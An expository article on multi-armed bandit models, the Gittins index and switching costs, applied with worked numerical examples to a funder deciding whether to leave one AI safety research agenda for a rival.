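# Switching Costs in Bandit Models and When to Abandon a Research Agenda

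## Research agendas as a bandit problem

A multi-armed bandit problem is a mathematical model of repeated choice among options whose value the chooser learns only by trying them. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates and must decide which lever to pull next. *Bandit Problems* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2008) describes it as a concise model of the tradeoff between exploration (trying each arm to find the best) and exploitation (playing the arm that currently looks best).

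Research planning is among the oldest uses of bandit models. Niño-Mora (2023), in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, traces the subject to William Thompson's work on how to divide patients between two treatments with unknown success rates. John Gittins, after whom the central result is named, wrote his 1968 thesis on allocating resources in chemical research. Richard Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* includes among the applications a researcher's choice of which open problem to spend time on.

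Suppose a funder supports AI safety research, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. For some years it has backed one agenda, or line of research. This incumbent produces decent and fairly predictable results. Then a less tested rival appears that could do much better but could just as easily rest on a mistake. For each year the funder backs the rival, it gives up a year of the incumbent's results. It has to decide whether to switch and, if it does and the rival disappoints, when to switch back.

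Real funders have many more than two agendas to choose from. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) organises about 800 links and is based on only about two hours of work per entry. A funder choosing from such a survey will know little about most of the agendas until it pays for work on them, which is the situation the bandit model describes.

### The parts of the model

An arm is one of the options, here an agenda the funder could back. In each period, here a year, the funder picks one arm to play.

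The state of an arm is everything known that bears on its future results. For an agenda, this is the funder's current belief about how good the agenda is, which the funder updates by Bayes' rule after each year of work. The state reflects the amount of evidence as well as the success rate. An agenda with two successful projects out of three and one with twenty out of thirty have the same success rate, but one more failure would change the funder's opinion of the first far more.

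The reward is the output of a year of work on the arm. If a fully successful agenda produces 1 unit of output a year, an agenda known to produce four-fifths as much has a reward of 0.8 a year. The model assumes that the funder can observe this output and compare it across agendas. That is a large assumption in AI safety, where people disagree about which results count as progress.

The discount factor β is the weight of next year's results relative to this year's. Results two years away have weight β², and so on, so a reward of 1 every year forever is worth 1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1−β) today, or 10 when β = 0.9. The factor can represent risk as well as impatience. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, use the standard equivalence between discounting by β and a fixed chance of 1−β that the whole problem ends after each period. For a funder, β = 0.9 can stand for a one-in-ten chance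 each year that its money runs out or that events make the research irrelevant, which gives an expected horizon of ten years.

A policy is a rule that picks the next arm after any possible history. Examples are "stay with the incumbent until it has two bad years in a row" and "always back the arm with the highest expected reward this year". A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total discounted reward.

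### The Gittins–Jones theorem

The number of combinations of states grows exponentially with the number of agendas, which makes it hard to find the optimal policy by working through them all. Ten agendas with twenty possible states each have 20¹⁰ joint states, about ten trillion. Niño-Mora notes that researchers long considered the problem intractable for this reason.

In a 1974 paper, Gittins and D. M. Jones showed how to assign each arm a single number, now called its Gittins index, that depends only on that arm's characteristics, its current state and β. Playing the arm with the highest index in every period is optimal. Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, give a stronger result: a policy is optimal only if it follows the index ranking, except on histories with probability zero. The funder with ten agendas can therefore solve ten small problems of twenty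 states each and compare the resulting indices.

The theorem rests on four conditions, and research funding fits some of them better than others.

The first assumption is that the funder plays exactly one arm at a time. Many funders can divide a budget between agendas, though a small organisation with one team often cannot.

The model also assumes that idle arms do not change, so an agenda that nobody at the organisation is working on must look the same in five years as it does today. Niño-Mora calls this a key assumption because it makes the problem tractable. When idle arms can change, they are called "restless". Index policies are then no longer optimal in general, and finding the best policy is computationally intractable even if every change is perfectly predictable. Of the four assumptions, this one probably fits AI safety worst. Other groups keep publishing about an agenda after one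 funder leaves it, and a new generation of AI systems can make an old agenda newly testable or irrelevant.

The arms must also be independent, so that work on one reveals nothing about another. Two agendas that share an untested premise violate this condition, because a year spent on one also gives evidence about the other. Wang (2023), in *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations*, shows that a weaker condition is enough: the arms may depend on a shared history, provided they are independent of each other given that history. This allows for agendas that build on the same established result, but not for those that share an untested premise.

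The last condition is geometric discounting over an infinite horizon, which means the same β every year and no final date. Banks and Sundaram cite a proof by Donald Berry and Bert Fristedt that the theorem needs discounting of this form. A funder facing a constant yearly risk of closure meets the condition, but a foundation that must spend its endowment by a fixed date does not, and neither does a funder convinced that the next four years will be decisive.

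So no real funder meets the conditions exactly. Scully and Terenin call their statement of the theorem "rather fragile", but they also collect problems it doesn't cover in which index-based policies still perform very well. That is a reason to start from the index and correct it where a condition clearly fails.

### What the index measures

An agenda's Gittins index is the yearly payment, λ, at which a funder would be indifferent between backing the agenda for another year and giving it up to receive λ every year forever. The funder considers no other agendas, and if it continues, it can still quit on the same terms in any later year. It should continue if λ is below the index and quit at once if λ is above it. An agenda certain to yield 0.8 every year has an index of exactly 0.8.

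The fallback can also be a single sum, M, which is equivalent to (1−β)M a year. Wang calls M the "equitable surrender value", the least the funder would accept to abandon the agenda now.

There is a second way to write the same number:

G = the largest attainable value of E[r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …] / E[1 + β + β² + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the yearly rewards, E denotes an expected value, and both sums run until the funder stops. "Attainable" means achievable by some stopping rule, which may use only what the funder has learned so far. Makowski, Piotrowski and Cieśliński (2026) explain in *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* that the numerator is the expected discounted reward up to stopping and the denominator is the expected discounted length of play. The index is thus the highest average reward per discounted year that the funder can get from an arm by choosing when to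 stop.

The index of an uncertain arm exceeds its expected reward because of this freedom to quit. Stopping after one year is always permitted, and the ratio is then this year's expected reward, so the index cannot be lower than that. A better rule is to continue after good news and stop after bad. Good agendas then run longer than poor ones, which raises the average. If there is nothing to learn about an arm, its index equals its expected reward.

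Weber gives figures for β = 0.9 and an arm that either succeeds or fails at each play, where at the outset every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Untried, the arm has an expected reward of 0.5 and an index of 0.703. After one success and two failures the expected reward is 0.40 and the index 0.5163. Another arm with five successes and six failures has a higher expected reward, 0.46, but an index of only 0.5156, so the optimal policy plays the less proven arm. (Weber's slides print the two expected rewards as 0.43 and 0.47, which counts the starting belief twice. The ranking is the same.)

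*On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (Weber, 1992) gives a fairly intuitive proof that always playing the arm with the highest index is optimal, even though each index is computed as if the other arms did not exist. Suppose a gambler must pay a fee for each play of an arm. The fee starts at the arm's index, drops to match the index whenever the index falls below it, and never rises. The gambler can at best break even under these fees, so no policy's expected rewards exceed its expected fees. The gambler breaks even by never leaving an arm whose index is above its current fee. Each arm goes through the same sequence of falling fees no matter when it is played, because idle arms do not change. The discounted total of fees is therefore largest when the gambler pays the highest fees first. Always playing the highest index both breaks even and maximizes this total, so it earns the most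 that any policy can.

### A rival that one year of work settles

Suppose the rival agenda is sound with probability p. Its expected yield in the first year is p, and that year's work reveals whether it is sound. Every year after that, it yields 1 if it is sound and 0 if it is not. Banks and Sundaram use this kind of arm in their own examples because its index has a short formula.

To derive it, give the funder a fallback of λ a year. Taking the fallback at once is worth λ/(1−β). Trying the rival first is worth p in the first year. From the second year on, the funder has either a sound agenda worth 1/(1−β), with probability p, or the fallback worth λ/(1−β), with probability 1−p. The index is the λ that makes the two plans equal:

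λ/(1−β) = p + β[p/(1−β) + (1−p)λ/(1−β)]

Multiplying through by 1−β gives λ = p(1−β) + βp + β(1−p)λ. The first two terms on the right add up to p, so

λ = p/(1−β(1−p)).

With β = 0.9 and p = 0.3, the index is 0.3/0.37, or 0.811, so an agenda that will probably prove worthless ranks slightly above an incumbent certain to yield 0.8 a year. By trying the rival, the funder gives up an expected 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 in the first year. In return, it has a 0.3 chance of gaining 0.2 a year from the second year onwards. That gain would be worth 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 today, so its expected value is 0.3 × 1.8 = 0.54. The trial therefore comes out ahead by 0.04, or about two weeks of a fully successful agenda's output.

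The index is sensitive to both inputs:

| Chance that the rival is sound | β = 0.8 (5 years expected) | β = 0.9 (10 years) | β = 0.95 (20 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.357 | 0.526 | 0.690 |
| 0.3 | 0.682 | 0.811 | 0.896 |
| 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.909 | 0.952 |

The rival's index depends just as much on how quickly researchers can tell whether the rival is sound. If this takes k years of work, and the rival yields p a year in expectation until then, the same reasoning gives an index of p/(1−βᵏ(1−p)). For p = 0.3 and β = 0.9, the index falls from 0.811 for a one-year trial to 0.693 for a two-year trial and 0.511 for a five-year trial. Few research agendas can be judged sound or unsound within a year, so the one-year figure is best read as a favourable case for the rival.

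### When moving has a price

The calculation above assumes that the funder loses nothing by moving, first to the rival and then, with probability 0.7, back again a year later. Banks and Sundaram find it hard to imagine an economic decision of any relevance in which people can switch without cost. A funder that changes agenda loses part of what its researchers know. It has to recruit or retrain, and the new team may need months before it produces anything. This loss is the switching cost, c, which is convenient to measure in the same unit as the rewards. If c = 0.5, a move loses the equivalent of half a year's output from a fully successful agenda. Returning to an agenda after leaving it also involves a loss, called the re-entry cost.

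People who work on AI safety disagree about whether a research programme is harder to start or to stop. One argument for continuing research of uncertain value in *When is AI safety research harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that a programme is much easier to stop than to start. A commenter replied that the opposite is often true, because a programme can be very hard to end once people earn their living from it. The two claims are partly about different things. Rebuilding a dispersed team uses up resources, which belong in the switching cost c. Resistance from people whose salaries depend on the work can delay the decision to switch without increasing the resources used by the switch itself.

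When switching is free, the Gittins–Jones theorem implies that the best choice depends only on the current states of the arms. Two funders with the same beliefs and discount factor should then back the same agenda (ties aside), whatever each backed last year. Once switching has a cost, the theorem fails, and both funders may be right to stay where they are, even if one backs the incumbent agenda and the other backs its rival. This dependence on past choices is called hysteresis, a term borrowed from the physics of magnets, where the magnetisation of iron depends on past magnetic fields as well as the present one.

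## Why no single ranking is optimal once moving has a cost

Banks and Sundaram proved that no index rule is optimal across all bandit problems with switching costs. This was not obvious, because a constant switching cost, unlike a final date, does not change the problem from year to year. A similar problem, in which the cost applies only to the first use of each arm, does have an optimal index.

The proof assumes that an optimal index exists and derives the scores it would have to give some very simple arms. It then finds two arms for which picking the one with the higher score is wrong.

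### Two agendas of known yield

Suppose the incumbent is certain to yield a₁ every year and the rival a₂, and that starting the rival costs c. Staying forever is worth a₁/(1−β). Moving is worth a₂/(1−β) − c. Moving is therefore better only if

a₂ − a₁ > c(1−β).

Multiplying a one-off switching cost c by 1−β converts it into an equivalent yearly charge. With c = 0.5 and β = 0.9, the charge is 0.05 a year, so a funder whose agenda yields 0.80 a year should move only to one that yields more than 0.85. With β = 0.8, the funder expects to have half as long to recoup the cost, so the required margin doubles to 0.10.

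Suppose the two agendas yield 0.80 and 0.82 a year, again with c = 0.5 and β = 0.9. A funder on the 0.80 agenda should stay, because an extra 0.02 a year is worth only 0.2 in total, less than the switching cost. A funder on the 0.82 agenda should also stay. If each agenda had just one score and funders chose the higher one, one of these two funders would switch by mistake. Equal scores would not fix this, because a funder could still break the tie by moving. An index must therefore depend at least on which arm is in use.

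Banks and Sundaram therefore allow every arm two scores, one for when it is in use and one for when it is idle. The scores may depend on anything about that arm, including its switching cost, but on nothing about the other arms. For an agenda certain to yield a, the natural scores are a when it is in use and a − c(1−β) when it is idle. An idle agenda yielding 0.85 then ties with one in use yielding 0.80, as it should. Any other optimal index must rank agendas of known yield in the same order, so it can differ from this one only by an order-preserving change of scale. Uncertain agendas can therefore be measured against known ones.

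### Exit costs and costs that depend on the pair

A funder may also pay to leave an agenda, for instance in severance. Banks and Sundaram show that exit costs can be converted into entry costs. An agenda with entry cost c and exit cost d is equivalent to one with entry cost c + d, no exit cost, and an extra reward of (1−β)d in every year of use.

An exit cost d is equivalent to a deposit of d that the funder pays on arrival and earns interest on until it leaves. If it leaves after t years, the interest is worth d(1−βᵗ) at the time of entry, so the net cost of the deposit is dβᵗ, which is the present value of paying d on departure. For d = 0.2, β = 0.9 and a stay of five years, both come to 0.118. The funder never paid a deposit on its initial agenda, but this raises the value of every plan by the same amount and so changes no decision.

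In a comparison of two known agendas, the cost of leaving the current one adds to the cost of entering the rival. Switching is worthwhile only if the rival's yearly advantage exceeds (1−β) times the sum of the two. From here on, all switching costs are treated as entry costs.

The conversion works because each cost belongs to one agenda. Real costs often depend on both the agenda a team leaves and the one it moves to, since moving is easier when the new agenda uses methods the team already knows. Banks and Sundaram regard it as clear that no index can be optimal in that case, because an index scores each agenda separately and cannot include a cost that depends on two. They therefore study a case more favorable to an index, in which each arm has its own cost, and find that no index is optimal there either.

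### The cost of coming back

A higher re-entry cost gives a funder more reason to stay with its current agenda, but only if it might return after leaving. Whether it would return depends on how badly the rival agenda could turn out, and a score based on the current agenda alone cannot include that.

The rival that one year of work settles, sound with probability p, makes this precise. Let c₂ be the cost of starting it and c₁ the cost of re-entering the incumbent, which is certain to yield a. The funder can stay forever, which is worth a/(1−β). Or it can try the rival for a year and come back if the rival fails, which is worth

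−c₂ + p + β[p/(1−β) + (1−p)(a/(1−β) − c₁)].

Apart from the two switching costs, this is the same trial as before. Setting the two values equal and solving for a gives the yield at which the incumbent and the rival tie:

a = (p − (1−β)[(1−p)βc₁ + c₂]) / (1−β(1−p)).

When both costs are zero, this is the rival's Gittins index. The new term in square brackets is the expected switching cost, which includes c₂ with certainty and c₁ a year later with probability 1−p.

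The formula holds only if returning is worth its cost, which Banks and Sundaram express as (1−β)(c₁ + c₂) ≤ p. If the re-entry cost c₁ is too high to meet this condition, the funder would stay with a failed rival rather than pay to return. The tie then comes at a = p − (1−β)c₂, whatever the exact value of c₁.

For β = 0.9, p = 0.3 and a starting cost of c₂ = 0.5, the tie moves as follows:

| Re-entry cost c₁ | Incumbent's yearly yield at which the two tie |
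|---|---|
| 0 | 0.676 |
| 0.5 | 0.591 |
| 1 | 0.505 |
| 2 | 0.335 |
| 2.5 or more | 0.250 |

When moving was free, this rival came out 0.04 ahead of an incumbent yielding 0.8. With both switching costs at half a year's output, the expected total cost is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.815, so trying the rival is now worse by 0.775, or about nine months of a fully successful agenda's output.

The table already proves the theorem for agendas with different switching costs. The rival and the cost of starting it are the same in every row, but the rival's idle score would have to be 0.676 when the incumbent is free to re-enter and 0.591 when re-entering it costs 0.5. A score that depends only on the rival cannot take both values.

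### The counterexample with equal costs

That leaves the case in which every arm has the same switching cost c, where a referee of the paper had suggested that an optimal index might still exist. Once c₁ and c₂ both equal c, the formula no longer contains anything specific to the incumbent. It gives the rival an idle score of

(p − c(1−β)[1 + β(1−p)]) / (1−β(1−p)), provided that 2c(1−β) ≤ p.

The score in use comes from the opposite comparison, in which the funder is on the uncertain agenda and the alternative is a known one. If the funder moves to the known agenda, it learns nothing there that would make it return, so it never pays a re-entry cost. It is indifferent between staying and moving when the known agenda's idle score equals p/(1−β(1−p)), which is the uncertain agenda's ordinary Gittins index. That index must therefore be the uncertain agenda's score in use.

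Comparisons with known agendas determine both scores, and an optimal index would have to use the same scores to compare two uncertain agendas. Banks and Sundaram set β = c = 1/2 and give the incumbent a 3/17 chance of being sound and the rival a 27/50 chance. One year of work on either agenda shows whether it is sound.

| | Incumbent, p = 3/17 | Rival, p = 27/50 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.300 | 0.302 |
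| Value of choosing it now | 0.592 | 0.580 |

A funder that followed the scores would move, and it would be wrong. Moving at once is worth 2 × 27/50 − 1/2 = 0.580, since with β = 1/2 a sound agenda is worth 2. If the rival fails, the funder does not come back: the untested incumbent would be worth 2 × 3/17 = 0.353 on average, and re-entry costs 0.5. The better plan is to test the incumbent for one more year and move only if it fails. This is worth

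3/17 + ½[2 × 3/17 + 14/17 × 0.580] = 0.592.

The rival's score of 0.302 is wrong because it is calculated as if a funder disappointed by the rival would return to the incumbent. Returning would make sense if the incumbent were known to yield 0.302 a year, since it would then be worth 0.604, more than the re-entry cost of 0.5. But the funder would not return to the actual incumbent. Without a return, the rival's score should be 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.290, below the incumbent's 0.300.

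The loss in this example is tiny, about 2% of what the best plan is worth, and β = 1/2 implies an expected horizon of only two years. Both numbers can be larger. Take β = 0.9, a switching cost of one year's output, an incumbent with a 5% chance of being sound and a rival with a 30% chance. The scores are 0.345 for the incumbent and 0.370 for the rival, which again favours moving. But moving now is worth 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2.00, while testing the incumbent first is worth

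0.05 + 0.9[0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 2.00] = 2.21.

By following the index, this funder loses 0.21, or two and a half months of a fully successful agenda's output. The incumbent is unlikely to succeed, but the funder has already paid to start it and would never pay to start it again. Under the assumption that idle arms do not change, the rival will be just as good next year. A cheap, decisive test of the incumbent is therefore worth finishing before the funder leaves. The calculation would change if the rival's researchers would take other jobs in the meantime.

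### What survives of the index

Li and Liu (2021), in *Multi-token Markov Game with Switching Costs*, describe the bandit problem with switching costs as a special case of the restless bandit problem. When the chooser leaves an arm, the arm moves to a copy of its old state with a fee attached. This violates the condition that idle arms stay as they are, even if the research itself has not changed. Restless problems are intractable in general, but that does not prove that this special case is.

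Li and Liu study a problem in which a player has several processes, each with a target, and wants to bring one of them to its target at the lowest expected cost. Every switch costs one unit. A funder paying for several possible routes to the same result is in a similar position. The Banks–Sundaram argument carries over, so no index is optimal here either, but Li and Liu prove that a simple index policy has an expected cost within a constant factor of the lowest possible. The policy gives the process in use its ordinary index and treats the switching cost of an idle one as an extra first step. For the discounted problem, *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits* describes a similar pair of scores, the continuation index and the switching index, which partially characterize the optimal policies.

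Another result covers switching costs that depend on which two processes are involved, provided these costs behave like distances. The method works in phases with growing budgets. Within each phase, it takes the processes in a fixed order, abandons each one when its index becomes too poor, and does not go back. Its total cost is also within a constant factor of the best possible. Such guarantees rule out unlimited losses as the number of options grows, but the constant factor can still be large, and neither result covers a funder that collects discounted rewards year by year.

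### Problems where an index is still optimal

An index remains optimal in some problems with switching costs. In most of them, the chooser never faces a re-entry cost that depends on how another arm turned out.

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, studied a searcher facing closed boxes with unknown prizes. Opening a box costs a fee and may take time. The searcher can stop whenever it likes and then keeps the best prize found so far, and it pays nothing to go back to a box it opened earlier. Each box has a reservation price z, which solves

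z = −c + βE[max(X, z)],

where c is the fee, X the unknown prize and β the discount for the time that opening takes. This is the certain prize that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box first. The optimal rule is to open the box with the highest reservation price next and to stop once the best prize in hand exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

Weitzman illustrates the rule with a research department that can develop two technologies but will use only one, at an interest rate of 10% per period. Alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. On its own, alpha is worth 55.5 and omega only 19.7. But omega has the higher reservation price (58.0 against 55.8), and developing it first is worth more (56.3 against 55.9 for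 starting with alpha). If omega fails, the department can still develop alpha, but if it starts with alpha and gets the good result, it won't try omega.

The opening fee doesn't invalidate the index because the fee depends only on the box itself. Scully and Terenin treat each box as a separate process with costs as negative rewards, so the fee is part of the box's first step. When c₁ is zero, the tie formula above likewise depends only on the rival and the discount factor. The 0.676 in the table's first row is therefore a genuine index, valid whenever coming back is free.

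Another exception is a server with several queues of waiting jobs and no new arrivals, which Van Oyen, Pandelis and Teneketzis (1992) studied in *Optimality of index policies for stochastic scheduling with switching penalties*. Switching between queues incurs either a lump-sum penalty or a delay. If all jobs in a queue have the same distribution of service times, an index rule is optimal. If the penalty depends on which two queues are involved, an index rule is no longer optimal in general, but some optimal policy is exhaustive, meaning the server finishes every job in a queue before leaving it. This model roughly fits an organisation with a fixed list of promised projects, but not a funder unsure whether an agenda is sound, because the jobs in these queues are known to be worth doing.

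Bergemann and Välimäki (2001), in *Stationary Multi Choice Bandit Problems*, found that the Gittins index remains equally valid with switching costs if the problem is stationary, even when the chooser runs several experiments at once. A stationary problem here is one with an unlimited supply of arms that look alike before anyone tries them, such as a worker's choice among a great many similar employers. Anyone who leaves a disappointing arm can replace it with a new one as promising as the old one first was, so has no reason to return. A programme of small grants to new researchers might come close to this, but large research agendas do not, because they are few and each is different.

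An index policy can also remain optimal when switching has no cost but is allowed only at certain times. Niño-Mora lists constrained switches among the extensions that keep index policies optimal, and *A General Framework of Multi-Armed Bandit Processes by Arm Switch Restrictions* (2018) proves this for a generalised Gittins index that allows stopping only at permitted times. Fixed-term grants impose this kind of restriction. Suppose the rival with p = 0.3 can be settled in one year, but the funder has to commit for three. At β = 0.9 its index drops from 0.811 to 0.613, the same as if the evidence had taken three years to arrive. The drop depends only on the rival and its grant terms, so a single ranking is still optimal.

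Kolonko and Benzing (1985), in *The Sequential Design of Bernoulli Experiments Including Switching Costs*, looked instead for simple rules that hold without an index. In their problem, a chooser divides a fixed number of trials between two arms, and each trial either succeeds or fails. The chooser knows the success rate of only one arm. The aim is to maximize expected successes minus expected switching costs. Two properties of the problem without switching costs still hold with them. Under the stopping rule, once the known arm is the best choice, the chooser uses it for all the remaining trials, since doing so reveals nothing new. Under the stay-on-a-winner rule, the chooser tries the unknown arm again after it succeeds. Kolonko and Benzing use these properties to build a simple algorithm for the optimal policy.

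### Which case research funding resembles

A choice among several uncertain agendas resembles the general case, in which no index is optimal. A funder can return to an agenda it dropped, but it usually has to pay to do so, and whether it wants to return depends on what it finds elsewhere.

Weitzman's box model is a good approximation only where the investment in starting an agenda lasts. A dataset or a piece of software may still be usable after three years away, but a dispersed team is not, and hiring another one is a re-entry cost. Weitzman also lists ways in which real research departs from the model. Funders can pay as they go, back out early, and pursue several projects in parallel. Some projects produce benefits before the search is over, in which case it can be best to begin with a cheap, modest project that the searcher expects to abandon. The model also assumes that boxes stay available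 forever. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) describes the version in which the searcher must take each prize at once or lose it as unsolved, and a simple answer as unlikely.

But many decisions about leaving an agenda are narrower than a choice among all agendas. A funder often has one incumbent whose yearly output it can predict fairly well and one serious rival it cannot yet judge. This is close to Kolonko and Benzing's problem, and the funder doesn't need a ranking to solve it. If a year of work would show how productive the rival is, the funder can enter its estimates of p, c₁ and c₂ in the tie formula and compare the result with the incumbent's yield. The re-entry cost is the easiest input to forget, and in the table it changes the result from 0.676 to 0.250.

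When the incumbent is also unproven, the funder has to compare whole plans, including what it would do if the chosen agenda failed. With two agendas that each take a year to settle, the funder has only four plans worth considering, because it can start with either agenda and then switch or stay if that one fails. With ten such agendas, it could try them in more than three million different orders.

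## Working out when to stay and when to switch

A funder with many agendas cannot compare every plan, so it needs a rule it can apply to one agenda at a time, even if the rule is sometimes wrong. *Multi-armed bandits with switching penalties* (Asawa and Teneketzis, 1996) proposed a rule that gives each agenda two indices, one for when it is in use and one for when it is idle.

### The continuation index and the switching index

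The continuation index applies to the agenda in use and is simply its Gittins index. The switching index applies to an idle agenda and subtracts the cost c of starting it from the expected rewards:

switching index = the largest attainable value of (E[r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …] − c) / E[1 + β + β² + …]

As before, the sums run until the funder stops. Each year, the funder compares the continuation index of its current agenda with the switching indices of all the others and works on the agenda with the highest index.

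For the rival that one year of work settles, the best stopping rule is to quit if the rival fails. The switching index is then

(p − c(1−β)) / (1−β(1−p)).

With p = 0.3, β = 0.9 and c = 1, the rival has a continuation index of 0.811 and a switching index of 0.541.

The same cost lowers the switching index of a speculative agenda more than that of a safe one, because the formula spreads the cost over the expected discounted length of play. A funder that starts an agenda of known yield never leaves it, so the discounted length is 10 years and a cost of 1 lowers the index by 0.10. The funder will probably leave the speculative rival after a year, so its expected discounted length is only 3.7 years and the same cost lowers its index by 0.27. An idle agenda known to yield 0.6 a year therefore ranks below the rival when starting is free, but above it when starting either one costs more than 1.24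 years' output.

A move can also delay work, since workers may need training or a laboratory may need equipment. *Two-Stage Index Computation for Bandits with Switching Penalties II* (Niño-Mora, 2007) gives a version of the switching index that counts the delay as time spent on the new agenda and discounts the later rewards accordingly. A one-year delay with no other cost lowers the rival's index from 0.811 to 0.624, about as much as a starting cost of 0.7 would.

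Each index is a maximum over stopping rules, and Asawa and Teneketzis also proved that a funder following an optimal policy needs to decide whether to switch only when the rule that achieves the relevant index requires stopping. For an agenda the funder has just started, this happens when the continuation index falls below the switching index the agenda had on entry. A funder that moves to a rival with a continuation index of 0.811 and a switching index of 0.541 can therefore ignore a disappointing result that lowers the continuation index to 0.6. This assumes, as the basic model does, that idle agendas don't change in the meantime.

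The result narrows down when an optimal policy might switch, but it does not determine the right choice at those times. Asawa and Teneketzis say that finding the optimal policy in general is still difficult.

### Why these two numbers

Both indices are break-even wages. Suppose the funder has only one agenda and must pay a wage for each year of work on it, while resting is free. The continuation index is the highest wage at which another year on an agenda already in use is worthwhile. The switching index is the highest wage at which starting work on an idle agenda is worthwhile, given that the rewards must also cover the switching cost c.

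The statistician Peter Whittle used break-even wages of this kind in 1988 to define an index for restless bandits, which include bandits with switching costs. Niño-Mora (2007), in *Two-Stage Index Computation for Bandits with Switching Penalties I*, proved that the Whittle index of an arm with a switching cost is the pair of indices that Asawa and Teneketzis had defined. *Some indexable families of restless bandit problems* credits Niño-Mora with first suggesting that bandits with switching costs be treated as restless, and extends this approach to some penalties that depend on the states of both the project being left and the one being entered.

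At any given wage, the states of an agenda fall into three groups. In the best states, the agenda is worth both starting and continuing, and in the worst it is worth neither. In the states between, which Niño-Mora calls the hysteresis region, it is worth continuing but not starting. At a wage of 0.7, the untested rival is in this region because 0.7 lies between its two indices.

With two agendas, the wage comes from what the other agenda offers. Suppose again that every move costs 1. A funder on the untested rival compares the rival's continuation index of 0.811 with the incumbent's yield minus 0.10, so it should leave only if the incumbent yields more than 0.911. Under the two-index rule, a funder on the incumbent moves only if the incumbent yields less than 0.541. If the yield is between those two values, both funders should stay under this rule.

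The restless view also made the switching index faster to compute. Asawa and Teneketzis had proposed calculating both indices together by doubling the number of states, which takes eight times as much arithmetic as calculating the Gittins index alone. Niño-Mora's method computes the Gittins index first, then uses the intermediate results to find the switching index. In tests on arms with up to 5,000 states, the second step took seconds, while the whole calculation took hours.

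Whittle's approach has a theoretical justification for large portfolios. He replaced the requirement to work on a fixed number of projects in every period with the weaker requirement to do so on average. Niño-Mora reviews later work by Richard Weber and Gideon Weiss, who showed that, under a technical stability condition, the resulting index policy approaches the best possible average reward per project as the number of projects and the number worked on grow in proportion. This result does not guarantee that the policy will perform well for a funder choosing one agenda out of two.

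### How the rule performed on random problems

Niño-Mora tested the two-index rule on problems small enough for a computer to solve exactly. The main experiment used 100 random pairs of arms with ten states each. Rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1, and the discount factor ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. The cost of starting an arm ranged from 0 to 1, so the highest cost equaled the highest reward an arm could produce in one period.

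The rule's average loss was below 0.25% of the optimal value at every combination of cost and discount factor. The loss was largest at a cost of about 0.3 and rose with the discount factor. It fell to zero at a cost of about 0.9, where both the rule and the optimal policy pick one arm and keep it. In another experiment with 100 sets of three eight-state arms, the average loss stayed below 0.3%.

The plain Gittins rule, which ignores switching costs, did worse. In the two-arm experiment, the two-index rule's average loss was always less than 40% of the Gittins rule's. When the cost of starting an arm varied at random with its state, it was below 4%. Malekipirbazari (2025), in *Optimizing sequential decision-making under risk*, adapted the switching index for risk-averse decision-makers and reports that it averaged close to 99% of the optimum in tests with high switching costs.

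Niño-Mora's experiments are easier for the rule than a typical funding decision in two ways. Both arms start idle, so the first choice does not involve leaving an agenda that the funder might later have to pay to re-enter. An arm's state this year also barely predicts its state a few years later, because Niño-Mora filled each row of the transition matrix with random numbers and scaled them to add up to 1, so with ten states an arm can move almost anywhere in one step. A research agenda that turns out to rest on a mistake does not recover in this way. The losses are also averages, so errors in particular cases can be large.

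### Where the rule misleads

The one-year rival is such a case. Take p = 0.3, β = 0.9 and a cost of 1 for every move, including a return. If moves were free, the funder should leave any incumbent yielding less than 0.811 a year. The two-index rule lowers this threshold to 0.541. The exact threshold, from the formula that includes the re-entry cost, is 0.370.

Suppose the incumbent yields 0.45. Staying is worth 4.5. Under the two-index rule the funder moves and comes back if the rival fails, which is worth

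−1 + 0.3 + 0.9[0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (4.5 − 1)] = 4.205.

The loss is 0.295, or 6.6% of what staying is worth. The plain Gittins rule gives the same wrong answer here, and it goes wrong over a much wider range:

| Incumbent's yearly yield | Best choice | Loss under the Gittins rule | Loss under the two-index rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | move | none | none |
| 0.45 | stay | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| 0.60 | stay | 14.2% | none |
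| 0.80 | stay | 19.9% | none |

The error comes from the re-entry cost, which the switching index leaves out because it is calculated from the rival alone. The expected cost of going back to the incumbent is 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63. The loss is greatest, at almost 12%, when the incumbent yields just under 0.541.

When the incumbent's yield is known, the error always makes the funder move too readily. It matters most for speculative rivals, because the funder is likely to abandon them. If the rival had a 90% chance of being sound, the two-index threshold would be 0.879 and the exact one 0.869, a difference too small to matter when the inputs are such rough estimates.

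This error in the rule does not arise when a funder who is backing the rival agenda is deciding whether to return to an incumbent whose yield is known, because the funder would not switch again after returning.

### Solving the problem directly

With only two or three serious agendas, the funder can find the optimal policy by dynamic programming and doesn't need an index. Dynamic programming means working backwards from a distant final year and choosing the best action in every possible situation. Niño-Mora used an exact solution of this kind as the benchmark in experiments.

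The calculation rests on one equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Let V(j, x) be the value of the best plan when the funder is on agenda j and x describes its beliefs about all the agendas. Then

V(j, x) = the largest value, over all agendas k, of rₖ(x) − cⱼₖ + βE[V(k, x′)].

Here rₖ(x) is the expected output of a year on agenda k, cⱼₖ is the cost of moving from j to k (zero if the funder stays), and x′ describes the funder's beliefs after that year.

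1. List the possible states. Each state records the evidence so far on every agenda and which agenda is in use.
2. For each state and each choice, write down the year's expected output, the cost of moving if there is one, and the probability of each state that could follow.
3. Choose a final year, perhaps thirty years away. Value each state in that year as if the funder then had to pick one agenda and keep it forever.
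4. Go back one year at a time, using the equation to find the best choice and its value in each state.
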